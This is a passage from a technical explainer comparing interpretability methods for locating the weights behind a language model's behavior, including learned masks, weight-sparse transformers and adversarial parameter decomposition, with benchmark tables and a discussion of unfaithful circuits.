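The planted neurons in the table make up 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, and each method selected 0.1% of the neurons in every layer. The deletions removed 0.5% of the neurons in GPT2-XL. The times are for one passage in Pythia-6.9B.

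| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the passage | Accuracy lost on others | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 58% | 57.1 points | 4.8 | 1 minute |
| Slimming | 59% | 57.8 | 6.4 | 12 seconds |
| Zero-Out | | 46.1 | 4.8 | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 53% | 40.8 | 3.4 | 43 minutes |
| Activations | 11% | 29.5 | 4.7 | 0.3 seconds |
| Random | | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

In another version with 1% of neurons planted, Hard Concrete ranked 88% of them in its top 5%, compared with 53% for Zero-Out and 36% for integrated gradients. The two learned masks scored highest in both kinds of test.

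Zero-Out's result is the most informative for pruning scores because Zero-Out measures the exact effect of deleting each neuron, without the error of a first-order estimate. It still performed worse than masks that took a minute or less, which suggests that much of the problem with single scores would remain even if every score were exact. Chang and colleagues likewise attribute the masks' success to learning about many neurons at once.

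Deleting the neurons selected by the masks did more damage to other passages than deleting those selected by integrated gradients, but it also did more damage to the target, so the masks aren't necessarily less specific. Deleting the 0.1% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered GPT2-XL's score by 34.6 points on the target and 2.4 on other passages, about the same ratio as with integrated gradients at 0.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, a similar comparison favored integrated gradients.

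Some of the damage fell on related passages. Deleting the neurons for one address also hurt other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The model may store related passages in shared neurons, or the mask may fail to separate the neurons each passage uses. The training objective included no other passages to preserve, so it did not steer the mask away from shared neurons.

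The planted test may also be easier than the real problem, because the researchers trained a few neurons to hold a whole definition. The benchmark did not include SNIP or Wanda, and it did not score single weights. The most similar method to SNIP that it included is integrated gradients, which measures the slope at 20 points, while SNIP measures it at one.

### Keeping the set and removing everything else

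Experimenters can test a short list of high-scoring weights only for necessity, because the list leaves out most of what a behavior needs. A learned mask gives a candidate for the complete set, so they can also test whether those weights are sufficient.

Passing the sufficiency test is partly automatic, because training selected the set of weights to pass it. The test is informative only on new examples, but Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier circuit studies evaluated their circuits on the examples used to find them. Necessity is a more independent check, because the training objective doesn't include it.

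In Edge Pruning, a removed edge still delivers an output from a matched prompt, which includes the grammar and context the two prompts share. The 1,041 edges kept in CodeLlama are therefore enough to carry what differs between two logic puzzles, but they can't process language by themselves.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran both tests on models trained to have small circuits. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with all weights active and gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This is magnitude pruning applied throughout training, so the network keeps adapting to it.

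The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues then trained masks over neurons and other small units for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They replaced each removed unit's activation with its average. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved task performance, and removing the circuit from the intact model severely damaged it.

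The circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied that distinction to the end of the string. Another circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error. The intact model made that error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than a successful deletion.

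Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains unsolved. They also can't show which weights refusal depends on in an existing chat model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, but that this was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. A single weight may be the wrong unit to explain in ordinary models.

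### When the mask supplies the behavior

Training millions of on/off switches for a network's weights can greatly change what the network does. Arora and Teuscher describe "supermasks", which make a random, untrained network perform a task just by turning weights off. A mask trained to find the weights that an existing behavior depends on could likewise create the behavior instead of finding those weights.

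Suppose one part of a model adds 4 to the score for the word "is" and another subtracts 4. The intact model has no preference for "is". A mask that removes only the second part creates a strong preference, and the remaining part then looks like a circuit for that preference.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) showed that this is a real risk. Drori trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. He then trained masks for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10, so the false circuit was larger, but not by enough to raise suspicion.

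Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the intact model. In one circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the person's name spread its attention evenly. In another, a unit detected questions in the pruned model but not in the intact one.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people had opposite genders in every training example, so a mask could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced masks that followed the second rule. The intact model can't have been using that rule, because it gave the right answer for 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender.

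Drori replaced removed units with zero. This gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, but he later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Layer normalization also contributed, because it scales up the few activations that remain when most units are removed. Holding the scale at its original value made circuits much larger, and it improved performance on the new sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

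Several controls can detect a behavior that the mask search created. Researchers can run the search on a random network, as Cao and colleagues did, or on a nonsense task. For refusal, they could train the same kind of mask on a base model that rarely refuses. If the masked base model refused as often as the masked safety-trained model, the original mask would not be evidence about safety training. Training the mask to match the model's own predictions, as in Edge Pruning, excludes tasks the model can't do, but the masked model could still produce those predictions through a different computation. Testing on different inputs and comparing each unit's activity before and after pruning help detect this.

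A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition proposed a stricter test. An adversary takes the parts that the mask doesn't keep and chooses which to remove and which to leave in, to do the most damage. In the example with "is", the adversary would leave in the part that subtracts 4, and the false preference would disappear.

### Splitting matrices into parts

Parameter decomposition builds that test into a search for better units than single weights. A small matrix shows why other units might help:

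| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

This matrix is the sum of two simpler matrices, one with 2 in every position and one with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The second contributes nothing when the inputs are (1, 1), and the first contributes nothing when they are (1, −1). So the network uses only one of the two matrices on each of these inputs, but every weight belongs to both, and deleting any weight damages both.

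Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, learn such parts with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Each part, or subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one pattern in the inputs and produces one pattern in the outputs. The original matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns. A remainder term, which training keeps small, makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix.

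A second network predicts the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token, a number g from 0 to 1. Training pushes these numbers down, so that few subcomponents count as important on any input. To test the predictions, training also multiplies each subcomponent by a value between g and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The model's output must stay nearly the same whether these values are random or chosen using gradients to cause the largest error.

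This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. A simple mask could discard two parts that cancel each other, but VPD has to count both as important. Another penalty discourages parts that are important on many inputs, because training could otherwise merge unrelated mechanisms into one.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 per token. Many subcomponents responded to recognizable kinds of text, and those in attention layers often spanned several heads.

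For a specific behavior, they optimized the importance values again after the decomposition to keep only the parts that behavior needs. They traced the resulting circuits for choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and closing a bracket. They also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

The decomposition loses some accuracy. The original model's loss was 2.71 per token. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent on, 2.84 with random strengths, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important subcomponents on. The original model had reached that last range after 8% to 12% of its training.

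Robustness to the adversary was limited. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing a badly chosen combination of "unimportant" parts can do more harm than making the predictions uniform. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable anyway. Even so, "unimportant" here means only unimportant under random and mildly adversarial removal.

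The method also takes a lot of compute. Judging by the matrix sizes, the subcomponents contain two to five times as many numbers as the weights they replace, and training requires repeated runs of the model plus the adversary's search. Llama-3.1-8B is more than 100 times larger than the model in this study. The smaller model also had no safety training and no refusal behavior to explain.

### Comparing the methods

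The methods differ most in their counterfactual, the altered network that each one compares with the real one.

| Method | Unit | Counterfactual | Cost | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | One weight | None | Sorting the weights, no data | The weight is large |
| Wanda | One weight | The weight at zero, judged by its row's output | Forward passes over a calibration set | On this text, the weight strongly affects its row's output |
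| SNIP | One weight | A slightly smaller weight, extrapolated to zero | A forward and a backward pass per batch | The loss on these responses is sensitive to the weight |
| SNIP plus ablation | A set of weights | The whole set at zero | SNIP, plus a full evaluation of each set and control | The behavior needs the set, to a measured degree |
| Activation patching | One component's activation | Its activation on another prompt | A forward pass per component, or a few passes for a first-order estimate | The component carries a difference between the prompts that affects the answer |
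| Learned mask | A set of weights, neurons or connections | Everything outside the set at zero, at its average, or at its value on another prompt | A training run per behavior, from seconds to over 1,000 GPU-hours | The set is sufficient on the tested inputs, and also necessary if removing it ends the behavior |
| Parameter decomposition | Rank-one parts of matrices | Many partial removals of the other parts, random and adversarial | A long training run per model, so far only on small ones | These parts are sufficient for a given output under the removals tested |
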